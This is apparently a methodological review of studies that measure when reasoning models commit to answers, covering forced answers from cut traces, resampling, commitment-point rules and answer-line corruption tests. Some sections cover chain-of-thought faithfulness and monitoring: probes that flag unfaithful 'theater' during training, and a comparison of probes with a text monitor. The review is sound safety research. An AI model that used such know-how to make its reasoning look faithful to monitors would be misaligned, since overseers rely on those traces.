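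The abstract gives 42 per cent as the failure rate among recoverable problems, but the 208 failures are 42 per cent of all 500 problems. If 350 problems were recoverable, the failure rate among those was 59 per cent, which fits Wang and Zhu's remark that forcing failed on most of them.

These choices can reverse a comparison. Going by the mean share, the larger Qwen3 model has a bigger gap with thinking on (54 points) than with it off (41). The accuracies that Wang and Zhu list by benchmark imply a smaller gap with thinking on (41 points) than with it off (47).

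### The total variation bound

Wang and Zhu support their account with a short mathematical result. For a given cut, let P be the distribution of final answers under free continuation and Q the distribution of forced answers. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of answers:

d(P, Q) = the maximum over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

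Write a* for the correct answer. The bound is

P(a*) − Q(a*) ≤ d(P, Q)

The left side is the gap for that problem. The bound holds because the set A that contains only a* is one of the sets over which the maximum is taken, so the difference for that set can't exceed the maximum.

Suppose the pen problem gave these probabilities after a cut:

| Answer | Free continuation (P) | Forced answer (Q) |
|---|---|---|
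| 28 (correct) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 24 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 36 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The gap is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. The two distributions differ most on the set containing 28 and 24, which has probability 0.95 under free continuation and 0.40 when the answer is forced, so the total variation distance is 0.55. From the gap alone, an experimenter would know only that this distance is at least 0.40.

The bound is correct and holds for any two distributions, regardless of why they differ. Wang and Zhu attribute the distance to the answer prompt, but the same inequality would hold if the prompt were harmless and the model hadn't yet subtracted 8 from 36.

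Greedy decoding can also create a gap on its own. Suppose that under both procedures the model has a 55 per cent chance of answering 36 and a 45 per cent chance of answering 28, which is correct. Sampled continuations would be correct 45 per cent of the time, but a greedy forced answer would always be 36. This can't explain the two printed examples, where all eight continuations were correct, but it may contribute to the gap on problems where sampled answers vary more.

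The bound doesn't apply to the gap of 36 points either, because that figure comes from a threshold. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of answering each problem correctly under both procedures, about 96 per cent of problems would have at least six correct continuations out of eight. The threshold definition would then produce a gap of 6 points between identical distributions.

### Did the model already know the answer?

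Wang and Zhu's own control gives the most direct evidence for the rival reading. They had the 32-billion-parameter thinking model solve the problems with no partial trace. On the MATH-500 problems it solved in at least one of four full attempts, a majority vote over eight fresh traces was right 87.6 per cent of the time, while free continuations from the 10 per cent cut scored 89.0 per cent. The first figure is a majority vote and the second a mean share, so they are not quite the same statistic, but the first tenth of the trace seems to have added very little. On GPQA-Diamond, the first tenth added between 0.2 and 3.4 points for the four configurations in the same comparison.

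Wang and Zhu accept that the model can solve most of these problems unaided, but argue that the partial trace holds an answer the model has already computed. The control doesn't support the second claim. If the model does about as well with an empty trace, success from the 10 per cent cut shows that it can solve the problem, not whether it had already done so. This is plainer at the 2 per cent cut, where the trace is about 60 tokens long, hardly more than a restatement of the question, and free continuation already scored 90 per cent.

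Wang and Zhu also damaged the partial traces by replacing 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones. At the 10 per cent cut, this lowered the free-continuation score on 50 problems only from 97.5 to 94.8 per cent. They infer that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state, but a model that barely needs the partial trace would give the same result.

Another of their tables gives 71.8 per cent for solving from scratch and 85.0 per cent for their early-stopping method. This 13-point lead doesn't measure what the first tenth of the trace contributed, because the early-stopping method could also try later cuts and fall back on the finished trace. The 71.8 per cent matches the 87.6 per cent above if 410 of the 500 problems were solvable, since 359 correct answers would be 71.8 per cent of 500 and 87.6 per cent of 410.

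Some of the evidence points to the prompt. Extra reasoning time is unlikely to explain the 36-point spread between wordings, because all five had the same 64-token limit and the two without an opened box, which left the model freest to keep writing, did worst. In the alternating sum, the forced answer was still 50 with four fifths of the trace in place, even though the model had had ample room by then to find the sign. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS scored only 19 per cent when forced to answer at the first cut. Guessing among the four options would score 25 per cent, which suggests that some of its outputs were not option letters.

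A correct forced answer is hard to interpret too. Wang and Zhu found that 9 to 16 per cent of forced answers were correct on problems they class as unsolvable because all four full traces failed. Some of these may be lucky guesses or remembered answers, and in others the model may have had the right answer early and then changed it after more reasoning. Wang and Zhu say their analysis of the gap accounts for this, but they describe no correction. So forced accuracy of 34 per cent doesn't mean the model had worked out a third of the problems.

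For the larger Qwen3 model, the wording of the answer prompt made a difference of up to 36 points, though part of that may come from the extractor. Even the best wording fell 39 points short of free continuation. When a long continuation produces the answer and no short prompt does, the simpler explanation is that the model still had reasoning to do. A prompt better than these five might still recover some of the 39 points.

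### Holding the answer prompt fixed

If the same answer prompt follows both a cut trace and a free continuation, its wording can't explain why the answers differ. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, used this design to study whether one model can benefit from another's reasoning. Three stronger models wrote traces, and four weaker ones received them a tenth at a time. The weaker model either answered at once or continued the reasoning first. In both cases, its answer followed the same prompt, for instance "Based on the reasoning so far, the final answer is:".

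On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers, 94.5 per cent of the first correct forced answers came only after the correct number had appeared in the text. When models could continue freely, 88.1 per cent of the first correct answers came before the number appeared. Forced models mostly copied the answer from the text, while models that could continue mostly worked it out. On logic puzzles with many-part solutions, an average of 82.8 per cent of the parts had already appeared in the text when forced models first got everything right, compared with 37.7 per cent for models that could continue.

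The result was different for knowledge questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 64.4 per cent of the first correct forced answers came before the text gave the answer away, probably because the weaker models already knew the answer or could pick it from the listed options. The AIME result is also a limited test of Wang and Zhu's claim, because the models that answered had not written the traces and so could not have held an unspoken answer from writing them.

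Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, also had models read their own traces, and compared two answer prompts at the same cuts. They used Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on three sets of mathematics problems. The two prompts produced different answers 54 per cent of the time when the cut fell in the first tenth of a trace, but only 16 per cent when it fell in the final third. The wording mainly affected which answer the model gave. It had little effect on accuracy, which differed by just 0.9 points between the prompts across all 46,360 pairs.

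A model that had settled on an answer early, even a wrong one, should have given that answer in response to both prompts. Mo and colleagues therefore regard most early forced answers as placeholders. Two annotators also labelled 134 cases in which successive forced answers gave the same wrong value. They judged that the model had not settled on that value in 56.7 per cent of cases and had in 24.6 per cent. The other 18.7 per cent were products of the answer format, such as the letter D in reply to a question that had no options. The model could still have stored an answer that neither prompt elicits, but these results give no evidence of one.

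*VERS* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much of the loss comes from the prompt and how much from the missing reasoning. It let a model reason until four forced answers in a row agreed, which took a median of about 540 tokens on 387 questions. Using the agreed answer gave an accuracy of 39.5 per cent, 13.7 points lower than letting the model finish its reasoning. When *VERS* closed the reasoning at the same place but let the model write an ordinary answer, accuracy was 49.4 per cent, a loss of only 3.9 points. So about 10 of the 13.7 points came back without any further thinking tokens. However, an ordinary answer may include a few lines of working, so those 10 points can't all be attributed to the forced prompt.

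### Why *Thought Anchors* uses resampling

The same problem arises when researchers measure which sentences in a trace matter. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) first tried forcing answers with nearly the same boxed prompt as Wang and Zhu's original. They stopped the trace at each sentence, sampled 100 answers, and measured how much adding the next sentence changed the distribution of answers. Sentences that carried out calculations scored highest.

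Bogdan and colleagues object that this method understates the effect of early steps. Suppose the correct answer depends on a calculation that the model always performs late in the trace. Forced answers will be wrong at every earlier point, even just after the sentence in which the model decides to do the calculation. The method then attributes the whole effect to the calculation and none to the decision.

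Their alternative is resampling, which means running many free continuations from the same point. To score a sentence, they proceed in three steps:

1. They sample 100 continuations that keep the sentence, and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes something in its place.
2. From the second group, they keep only the continuations whose replacement sentence differs in meaning from the original, as measured by sentence vectors. If the model writes the same thought again, the comparison reveals nothing about leaving it out.
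3. They compare the final answers of the two groups with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

In symbols, with p for the answers without the sentence and q for the answers with it, the score is

D(p ‖ q) = the sum over answers a of p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

Suppose that 90 per cent of continuations with the sentence give the answer 19 and 10 per cent give 20, and that without it the split is 40 to 60. The score is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. If the sentence made no difference, the score would be 0.

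One problem from the paper shows how the choice of method affects measured accuracy. It asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts from the rule that each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, which gives 20. But 6 is 110 in binary, and the leading digit needs no zero in front, so the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model sets out to convert the number to decimal (419,430) and then to binary. Under resampling, expected accuracy falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and jumps at sentence 13. Forced answers don't show this jump. Their accuracy at sentence 13 is 0, because the model has only announced the conversion and hasn't carried it out.

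Wang and Zhu's reasoning, applied to this jump, would imply that the model already had the answer, 19, at sentence 13 but couldn't output it. Bogdan and colleagues don't need to assume this, because on their account the sentence starts a calculation that leads to 19 about twenty sentences later. A high score under free continuation means that the model is on course for an answer, but it may not have one yet.

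Resampling and forced answers therefore measure different things and rank sentences differently. Under resampling, sentences that make a plan or express doubt matter more than calculations. Resampling cannot replace a forced answer for finding out what a model would answer at a given moment, because the model may change its answer as it continues reasoning.

Resampling also takes a lot of compute. The 20 traces in *Thought Anchors*, written by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on ten problems, averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. With 100 continuations per sentence, each about as long as the text it replaces, an average trace would take about 30 million tokens. Bogdan and colleagues note that the scores become noisy when few replacement sentences, such as fewer than ten, differ from the original. A model can also reach the same answer by another route, which makes a sentence look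 unimportant even if the original trace depended on it.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied a related problem, that a model may repeat a step after an experimenter removes it. They also compared resampling with hand-made edits to the reasoning in decision-making tasks. The edits had small and unstable effects by comparison, which they attribute to the edits being text the model would not have written itself. An answer prompt in the middle of a trace is also such text.

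## How a series of forced answers becomes a count of answer changes

Cutting a trace once gives one forced answer to compare with the model's final answer. Datta and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence, so they get a series of forced answers and need a rule for counting how often the answer changed and deciding when the model settled on it. Researchers use several such rules. Applied to the same series, these rules can give different results even on whether the answer changed.

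Datta and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 30 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort. They used multiple-choice questions with four options, mathematics problems with short numerical answers, questions that require the model to write a search query, and requests that require it to pick one tool from a list. The first forced answer in each series comes before any reasoning.

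### Switches, transient flips and smoothing

An answer switch is any step at which the forced answer differs from the previous one. In a transient flip, the answer changes but soon returns to what it was. Datta and colleagues count a flip as transient if the changed answer lasts at most three steps. They also remove brief changes with hold-for-k smoothing, which accepts a new answer only after it has appeared k times in a row and repeats the last accepted answer until then.

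In this example, the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is D, and a seven-sentence trace ends in D. Step 0 is the answer before any reasoning, and both smoothed series start from it.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | D | C | C | D | C | D | D | D |
| Hold-for-2 | D | D | C | C | C | C | D | D |
| Hold-for-3 | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |

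The raw series has four switches, at steps 1, 3, 4 and 5. If the answer counts as settled after its last switch, it settles at step 5. Hold-for-2 smoothing leaves two switches, and the answer settles at step 6 because D has to appear twice before the rule accepts it. Another rule, which Parekh and Goyal use, takes the first step at which the forced answer is correct, and here that is step 0. (They start testing after the first reasoning step, so their own version would give step 3.)

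With hold-for-3 smoothing, C never lasts long enough to be accepted. The series then has no switches, and the answer counts as settled before the reasoning began. Datta and colleagues don't give the hold length behind their smoothed results, although that length can determine whether a trace counts as changed.

Their formula counts three transient flips in this series, even though the answer left D only twice. The extra flip is the D at step 3, which the formula counts as a departure from C because C came both before and after it. An average of three transient flips per trace can therefore mean that the answer left and returned fewer than three times.

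Datta and colleagues justify smoothing by arguing that brief reversals don't last long enough to affect the final output. Smoothing is reasonable for finding the final decision, but less suitable for testing whether the answer depends on the reasoning. At step 4 in the example, the model would have answered C, and sentence 5 brought it back to D. Smoothing can remove evidence of such dependence along with the noise.

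### Results by task

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, the model used for the headline figures. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the raw series and the second is for the smoothed series.

| Task | Traces | Answer changed at least once (%) | Switches per trace | Transient flips per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1,000 | 41.4 / 33.0 | 3.59 / 0.61 | 2.02 |
| Numerical answer | 500 | 80.6 / 76.5 | 7.15 / 1.64 | 3.40 |
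| Search query | 1,000 | 46.5 / 37.0 | 0.85 / 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Tool selection | 1,000 | 2.3 / 1.2 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.14 |

Datta and colleagues report an average of about three transient flips per trace across multiple-choice and numerical questions combined. Across the six model settings, the mean ranges from 0.97 to 2.29 on multiple choice and from 3.40 to 5.82 on numerical questions.

They also say that most traces with any change have only a few, which is true of the smoothed series. In the raw series, multiple-choice traces with at least one change averaged almost nine changes (3.59 divided by 0.414).

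The best-known figure from the paper is that Qwen3-4B's answer changes in only 32 per cent of queries. Pooling all 3,500 traces gives 31 per cent with smoothing and 37 per cent without, while weighting the four tasks equally gives 37 per cent with smoothing and 43 per cent without. The 32 per cent therefore probably describes smoothed series. It also depends heavily on the tool selection task, which supplies 1,000 traces with almost no answer changes. Without that task, the pooled figures rise to 43 per cent with smoothing and 51 per cent without.

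The accuracy figures point to the same difference between tasks. When Qwen3-4B had to answer after almost no reasoning, its accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 60 on numerical ones. It is fair to say that the model decides early when selecting tools, but not when doing mathematics.

The paper's other headline figure is that the model writes an average of 760 more tokens after its last switch. This fits the smoothed results, which average 756 tokens when each task has equal weight. The accompanying percentages make sense only if they exclude traces without a switch. After smoothing, about a dozen tool selection traces have a switch, and together they count for as much in the average as the 370 from the search task.

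Smoothing makes more of the reasoning look redundant because it removes late switches between answers. On problems from the 2026 AIME, it increases the text after the last switch from 660 tokens to 1,654, or from 16 to 33 per cent of the trace. Datta and colleagues conclude that 32 to 67 per cent of reasoning tokens on three harder benchmarks come after the last switch, but those figures are smoothed. Without smoothing, the range is 16 to 50 per cent.

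### How many transient flips could be sampling noise?

Datta and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to 0.6 for both the traces and the forced answers. Sampling at that setting could easily produce switches even if the model's preference never changed. Suppose that after every sentence the model gives D a probability of 80 per cent and C 20 per cent. A temperature of 0.6 sharpens this to about 91 and 9 per cent. Two successive draws then differ with probability 2 × 0.91 × 0.09, or about 0.16, so 40 further sentences would produce six or seven switches on average.

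For multiple-choice and numerical questions, Datta and colleagues record the most probable option or token instead of sampling one. The model in the example would give D every time, so sampling can't explain the flips on these tasks. Near-ties, where a small shift in probability swaps the top two options, are a more likely cause. Reporting the margin between those options would show how often this happened. The wording of the answer prompt can also lead the model to give intermediate values.

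Sampling applies to search queries, which the model writes out in full, and the general setting suggests that it applies to tool names too. Datta and colleagues report one forced answer per cut and no repeated draws from the same partial trace. Across the six settings, traces averaged 0.07 to 0.40 transient flips for search queries and 0.01 to 0.44 for tool selection. The paper does not rule out sampling as the cause of all these flips.

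The count for search queries is low partly because their traces are short. Qwen3-4B's search traces average about 230 tokens, against roughly 1,280 for multiple choice and 2,030 for numerical questions. Per 1,000 tokens, there are about 1.1 transient flips for search queries, 1.6 for multiple choice and 1.7 for numerical answers. Search is the only one of the three tasks with sampled answers, and its rate is no higher than the others, though its looser test of equality may hide some flips.

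In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 50 grade-school mathematics problems, once normally and once with the correct answer given as a hint. They sampled five forced answers every 30 tokens and counted the model as committed once four of the five matched its own final answer. The median commitment point came 73 per cent of the way through the trace without the hint and 3 per cent with it.

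That contrast is much too large to be noise, but five draws are too few to place the commitment point in a single trace. If the true match rate stays at 60 per cent, each cut has a 34 per cent chance of at least four matches in five draws. The chance that at least one of five cuts reaches that threshold is 87 per cent, so a rule that picks the first cut to reach it tends to place the commitment point too early. Shen and colleagues accept that one noisy cut can affect this measure, and they check it against averages over the whole trace.

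Repeated draws at the same point also show how certain the model is, which a single answer can't. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that answers forced from the forecasting model EF-32B at one fixed point were spread over several candidates. Reasoning then concentrated probability on the leading candidate for two thirds of the questions. A series that records only one answer per step would show no change on many of these questions, even though the model had become more certain.

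### Search queries and tool calls

The rule for deciding whether two answers are the same matters more for search queries and tool calls than for option letters, which either match or don't. Two queries or calls can be worded differently and still do the same thing, or look almost alike and do different things.

Datta and colleagues use a 0.9 threshold for cosine similarity to decide whether two queries are equal, without running the searches. To take made-up examples, "unemployment rate Spain 2019" and "unemployment rate Spain 2009" could easily pass as equal even though they ask for different facts. "Who founded the company" and "company founder name" might fail even though they would find the same page.

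The threshold also has a mathematical flaw as a definition of "same answer". If the first query equals the second and the second equals the third, the first should equal the third, but cosine similarity doesn't guarantee this. A similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees between two vectors. If each query's vector is rotated 25 degrees from the previous one, in the same direction, each neighbouring pair passes with a similarity of 0.91. A series of three such queries would have no switches, although the first and last are 50 degrees apart and have a similarity of only 0.64.

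A threshold slightly above or below 0.9 could also reclassify many traces. When Datta and colleagues stopped Qwen3-4B at random points that saved 91 per cent of its reasoning tokens, the early queries had an average similarity of 0.902 to the final ones, almost exactly at the threshold.

For tool selection, they record only the tool's name. This loses little information in their data because they chose tools that take no arguments. With ordinary tools, the same rule would count a payment of 10 dollars and one of 10,000 as the same answer, since both calls use the payment tool. It would also count two calls that do the same job through different tools, such as two weather services, as different answers. Because the answer prompt opens a tool call, the test can't detect when the model would otherwise have called no tool.

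Parekh and Goyal work with tool calls that include arguments. They set the commitment point at the step where the model writes a complete JSON call followed by a marker that ends the reasoning or the turn. If there is no such step, they use the first forced answer that matches the reference tool and arguments.

As described, the first part of this rule checks only that the call is complete, so a finished call to the wrong tool counts as a commitment, while the fallback requires a correct call. Two traces with the same commitment point may therefore lead to different actions, one right and one wrong.

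The fallback can also treat equivalent calls as different. If the reference gives a date as "2026-12-05" and the model writes "5 December 2026", an exact comparison finds no match, and the commitment point moves to a later step or disappears. Some tasks also need several calls, such as looking up an order and then cancelling it. If the first completed call fixes the commitment point, the planning for the cancellation comes after it and counts as redundant.

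### Other definitions of the commitment point

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, also use the first correct forced answer, but only for traces that end correctly. They count everything after it as redundant. If a 20-step trace first yields the right answer at step 4, its redundancy is 1 − 4/20, or 80 per cent. Across four reasoning models and two sets of mathematics problems, average redundancy was between 61 and 93 per cent. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the median trace yielded the right answer at its first step.

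A model that gives the right answer after one step may be able to solve the problem without a long trace, as in Wang and Zhu's tests. Zhai and colleagues also gave the same partial traces to a different model, GPT-4o mini, and measured redundancy 9 to 60 percentage points lower. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking on MATH-500, redundancy was 91 per cent when the model read its own trace and 31 per cent when GPT-4o mini read it. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is especially good at reading its own style of reasoning. Part of the gap could also come from problems that Qwen3 can solve unaided and GPT-4o mini can't. In either case, measured redundancy depends on both the trace and the model reading it.

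The first-correct rule can also count a lucky guess as a success, because it uses the first correct answer and ignores any later wrong ones. On a four-option question, a model that guessed at random at each step would have a 94 per cent chance of picking the right letter at least once in ten steps. Real forced answers are not independent guesses, so the true chance of a lucky success is smaller, but it grows with the number of cuts.

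In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measure confidence instead, recording the probability of the model's preferred answer after each sentence. They place the boundary at the sentence with the largest rise in that probability. They keep only traces where the model was wrong without reasoning and confidence rose by at least 0.5, so they would discard the example that starts with D. They also drop traces where two different answers, such as 28 and 29, begin with the same token. On average, such collisions with the final answer occurred in about 9 per cent of cases.

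For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence usually jumps in one sentence rather than building gradually. The boundary came after 13 to 23 per cent of the tokens for a Gemma 4 model and after 43 to 68 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. The jump may often occur at the sentence where the model first writes out the answer, which would be consistent with what Cheng and colleagues found on competition problems.

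Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. They tested this by altering numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME problems. When they changed 20 per cent of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent when they changed the same share after it. With half the numbers changed, the rates were 27 and 72 per cent.

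The comparison is biased towards their conclusion. When the damage came after the boundary, the model still had the first part of the trace intact, but when it came before, the model had no later text to help it recover. If damage to the later text changes the answer in 28 per cent of runs, that text can still affect the answer.

| Study | When the answer counts as settled | Traces included |
|---|---|---|
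| Datta and colleagues | After the last switch, raw or smoothed | All |
| Parekh and Goyal | At the first correct forced answer | All, with a score of zero if no forced answer is correct |
| Zhai and colleagues | At the first correct forced answer | Only those that end correctly |
| Shen and colleagues | When four of five forced answers first match the final one | All |
| Scalena and colleagues | At the largest rise in confidence | Only those that start wrong and gain at least 0.5 in confidence |

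### The first-correct rule as a training target

Parekh and Goyal use their commitment point to train models, so the choice of rule affects training as well as measurement. They label every step after the first correct forced answer as "theater" and train a probe to predict these labels from the activations of a frozen copy of the model. During reinforcement learning, the model generates eight traces per problem, and each trace is run through the frozen copy so that the probe can score it. If a trace's average score reaches a threshold, the trace gets no reward, even when its answer is correct.

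The method reduced the share of traces that the probe flagged from 26.7 to 7.6 per cent on 131 programming problems, and from 0.6 per cent (three traces) to zero on 500 grade-school mathematics problems. A GPT-4.1 judge without access to the probe scores rated 73 of 100 programming traces as faithful after this training, against 49 after ordinary training. The effect on accuracy depends on the measure. The best validation score during training rose from 30 to 37 per cent, but accuracy in the final test, which always took the most likely token, fell from 21.4 to 18.3 per cent.

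Parekh and Goyal say that their rule tests only temporal faithfulness, not whether the written reasoning supports or caused the answer. A trace that never yields a correct forced answer scores zero, the same as a trace with no theater, although the model may have been searching properly or repeating itself in a loop.

They also argue that the rule preserves self-correction. In one of their examples, the model first answers 1,200, then notices that it has to subtract a dragon's reach and changes its answer to 200. The commitment point comes at the correction, so the correction counts as useful. The rule protects only corrections made before the first correct answer. In the series D, C, C, D, C, D, D, D, their version puts the commitment point at step 3 and labels steps 4 and 5 as theater, although step 4 moved the forced answer to C and step 5 moved it back to D.

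The same problem affects sentences that check earlier work. In the pen problem, the forced answer would probably be correct once sentence 2 has worked out 28, so sentence 3, which checks the subtraction, would count as theater. A separate experiment would have to establish whether such a check can change an answer. The rule treats checks as if they can't, and the training then discourages the model from writing them.

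### Forced answers, probes and a text monitor

A probe is a second way to track the answer through a trace, and it doesn't require adding an answer prompt. Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from a partial trace: forcing an answer, reading the activations with a probe, and showing the text to a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used traces from DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B, on questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mainly tests recall, and the harder GPQA-Diamond.

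The forced answers come from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters after the opening of a JSON answer, so they contain no sampling noise. The probe combines activations from the whole partial trace. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, it matched the final answer 88 per cent of the time, averaged over positions in the trace, compared with 32 per cent for an ordinary probe that reads one token at a time. The monitor was told not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" unless the text clearly leaned towards an answer.

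On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise this by comparing how steeply each curve rises:

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
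| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means that the two curves rise at the same rate, which the paper interprets as genuine reasoning. Parallel curves score near zero even if one stays well above the other, so the value has to be read together with the starting gap. That gap depends partly on the monitor's instructions, because forced answers always name a letter, whereas the monitor has been told that "N/A" is better than an early guess. If the monitor had been encouraged to guess earlier, its curve would probably have caught up sooner.

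The probe and the forced answers show broadly the same difference between the two sets of questions, which is good evidence that the JSON prompt didn't cause it. They agree less on individual questions. Early in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, the forced answer was right more often than the probe when the two differed, but this advantage shrank as the trace went on. On GPQA-Diamond, both were wrong about 40 per cent of the time at the start. For GPT-OSS-120B, the probe did better on MMLU-Redux and the forced answer did better on GPQA-Diamond, possibly because Boppana and colleagues had trained the probe only on MMLU-Redux.

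In two smaller DeepSeek models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers were as accurate as the probe in the first half of the trace. Their accuracy then fell, while the probe's did not. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the forced answer relies too heavily on whatever the model is calculating at that moment. A last-switch rule would count these late changes in the forced answer as real changes of answer and place the commitment point near the end of the trace, much later than the probe would.

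High confidence doesn't guarantee that the answer is final, either. In one question about Python, the probe assigned 90 per cent confidence to option B after the trace had gone through each choice. At step 38 the trace identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. A rule that stopped at the first confident answer would have missed the change.

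### Correct answers that disappear later in the trace

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) shows an especially large gap between the first correct answer and a stable one. The study uses Olmo-3-7B, an open model with published versions from successive stages of its training. Dalton had the first and last of these versions write traces for 100 addition problems with two or four digits, then gave each version both sets of traces. With no reasoning, the two versions answered 99 and 98 per cent of the problems correctly. After two thirds of a trace, accuracy was 17 to 22 per cent. With the complete trace, it recovered to between 89 and 96 per cent.

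In a second experiment, Dalton tracked the answer through 231 traces for 77 problems with four or six digits. Dalton cut the traces at natural boundaries such as headings, sentences and single calculations, added the same answer prompt each time, and always took the most likely token. Dalton excluded outputs that continued reasoning before answering. Accuracy again started high, fell sharply and recovered near the end.

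Dalton counts the model as committed only from the point after which every forced answer is correct. Halfway through the trace, at most 18.8 per cent of the series had reached that point, whichever version wrote or read the trace. At the end, the share ranged from 40.0 to 84.4 per cent. These tests left out the last piece of reasoning, which often states the answer, and the figures include traces that ended in a wrong answer.

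On the 100 shorter problems, a rule that sets the commitment point at the first correct answer, including step 0, would place nearly all commitment points before the reasoning began. Requiring the answer to stay correct would place most of them late in the reasoning, which would support the opposite conclusion about how much of the reasoning was redundant.

Dalton points out that the answer prompt may have led the model to give a partial sum, so the drop in the middle doesn't show that the model lost the answer. Many of the mid-trace changes could therefore be false flips. The study used a single answer prompt, so its results don't show how many would disappear under another wording.

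Traces with mistakes are better evidence that the later text affects the answer. On ten problems, both versions answered correctly at step 0, with no reasoning, but the earliest version's reasoning led to a wrong answer. Dalton gave each version this faulty reasoning up to, but not including, the final answer. The earliest version gave the same wrong answer on all ten problems and the final version did so on seven, so the faulty text usually overrode the correct step 0 answer. Zhai and colleagues' redundancy figures would leave out all ten traces because they cover only traces that end correctly.

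## How a final answer line and its replacement text change the result

When a test corrupts steps inside a complete trace, the final answer line remains and the model can copy it, whereas cutting the trace removes any such line. Garcia measured the line's effect by replacing it with other text. The replacement text itself also changed the recorded answers, by an amount that depended on how the extractor treated minus signs.

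### Corrupting one third of a trace

Garcia took worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, so in the main tests the models read reasoning they hadn't written. Each solution ended with an answer line. Garcia split the steps into thirds and corrupted every eligible step in the first, middle or last third. Each model then read the question with the altered solution and answered, always picking its most likely next token. It could write up to 640 tokens, which gave it room to rework the problem.

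In the pen problem, corrupting the last third would turn "The answer is 28" into "The answer is 29". This damages the end of the reasoning and also gives the model a wrong answer to copy. To separate the two effects, Garcia repeated the test with the answer line replaced by a sentence that states no answer. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Part corrupted | With the answer line | With the line replaced |
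|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 96 |
| First third | 98 | 94.3 |
| Middle third | 97 | 89.7 |
| Last third | 21 | 92 |

With the answer line in place, corrupting the last third of the reasoning lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points, while corrupting either of the other thirds did not lower it. With the line replaced, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points and corrupting the middle third lowered it by 6.3. The answer line had created most of the apparent importance of the last steps. It had also hidden a small effect of the middle steps, because the model could copy the correct answer from the end whatever the middle contained. A researcher who ran only the version with the answer line would wrongly conclude that the model depends on the end of the reasoning and ignores the rest. The model did need the solution, since it got only 6 per cent right from the question alone.

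Garcia describes the change from a 76-point loss to a 4-point loss as a 19-fold reduction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 4-point loss runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points, so the ratio could be from about 11 to 95. Garcia also says both losses come from the same 300 problems, but in the detailed results the 76-point loss is for 100 problems. The contrast is still very large despite both issues.

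In a second experiment, Garcia varied the reasoning and the answer line independently, on 300 problems for Qwen 2.5-3B and 150 for Qwen3-8B:

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B, correct (%) | Qwen3-8B, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95 | 98.7 |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 35.3 |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2 | 4.7 |

Both models preferred the stated answer, but they also used the reasoning. When the answer line is wrong, correct reasoning raises accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger one. Garcia concludes that the quality of the reasoning hardly matters compared with the answer line, citing a difference of 1 to 5 points, but that range comes from the first two rows, where the model has a correct answer to copy.

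### A wrong answer line after correct reasoning

The third row of that table is a version of Garcia's conflicting-answer test, which keeps every reasoning step correct and changes only the answer line. On 500 problems, Qwen 2.5-3B gave the planted wrong answer 63 per cent of the time. On a shared set of 100 problems, the rate for larger Qwen 2.5 models fell from 59 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 6 per cent at 14 billion and 1 per cent at 32 billion.

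Garcia's headline figures show a steeper decline, from 100 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 30 at 14 billion and 1 at 32 billion. These figures combine two versions of the test, and the 14-billion one comes from a different model family, Phi-4. The 100 per cent figure also depends on ignoring minus signs. Qwen3-14B still followed the wrong line on 48 per cent of problems, so size isn't the only influence.

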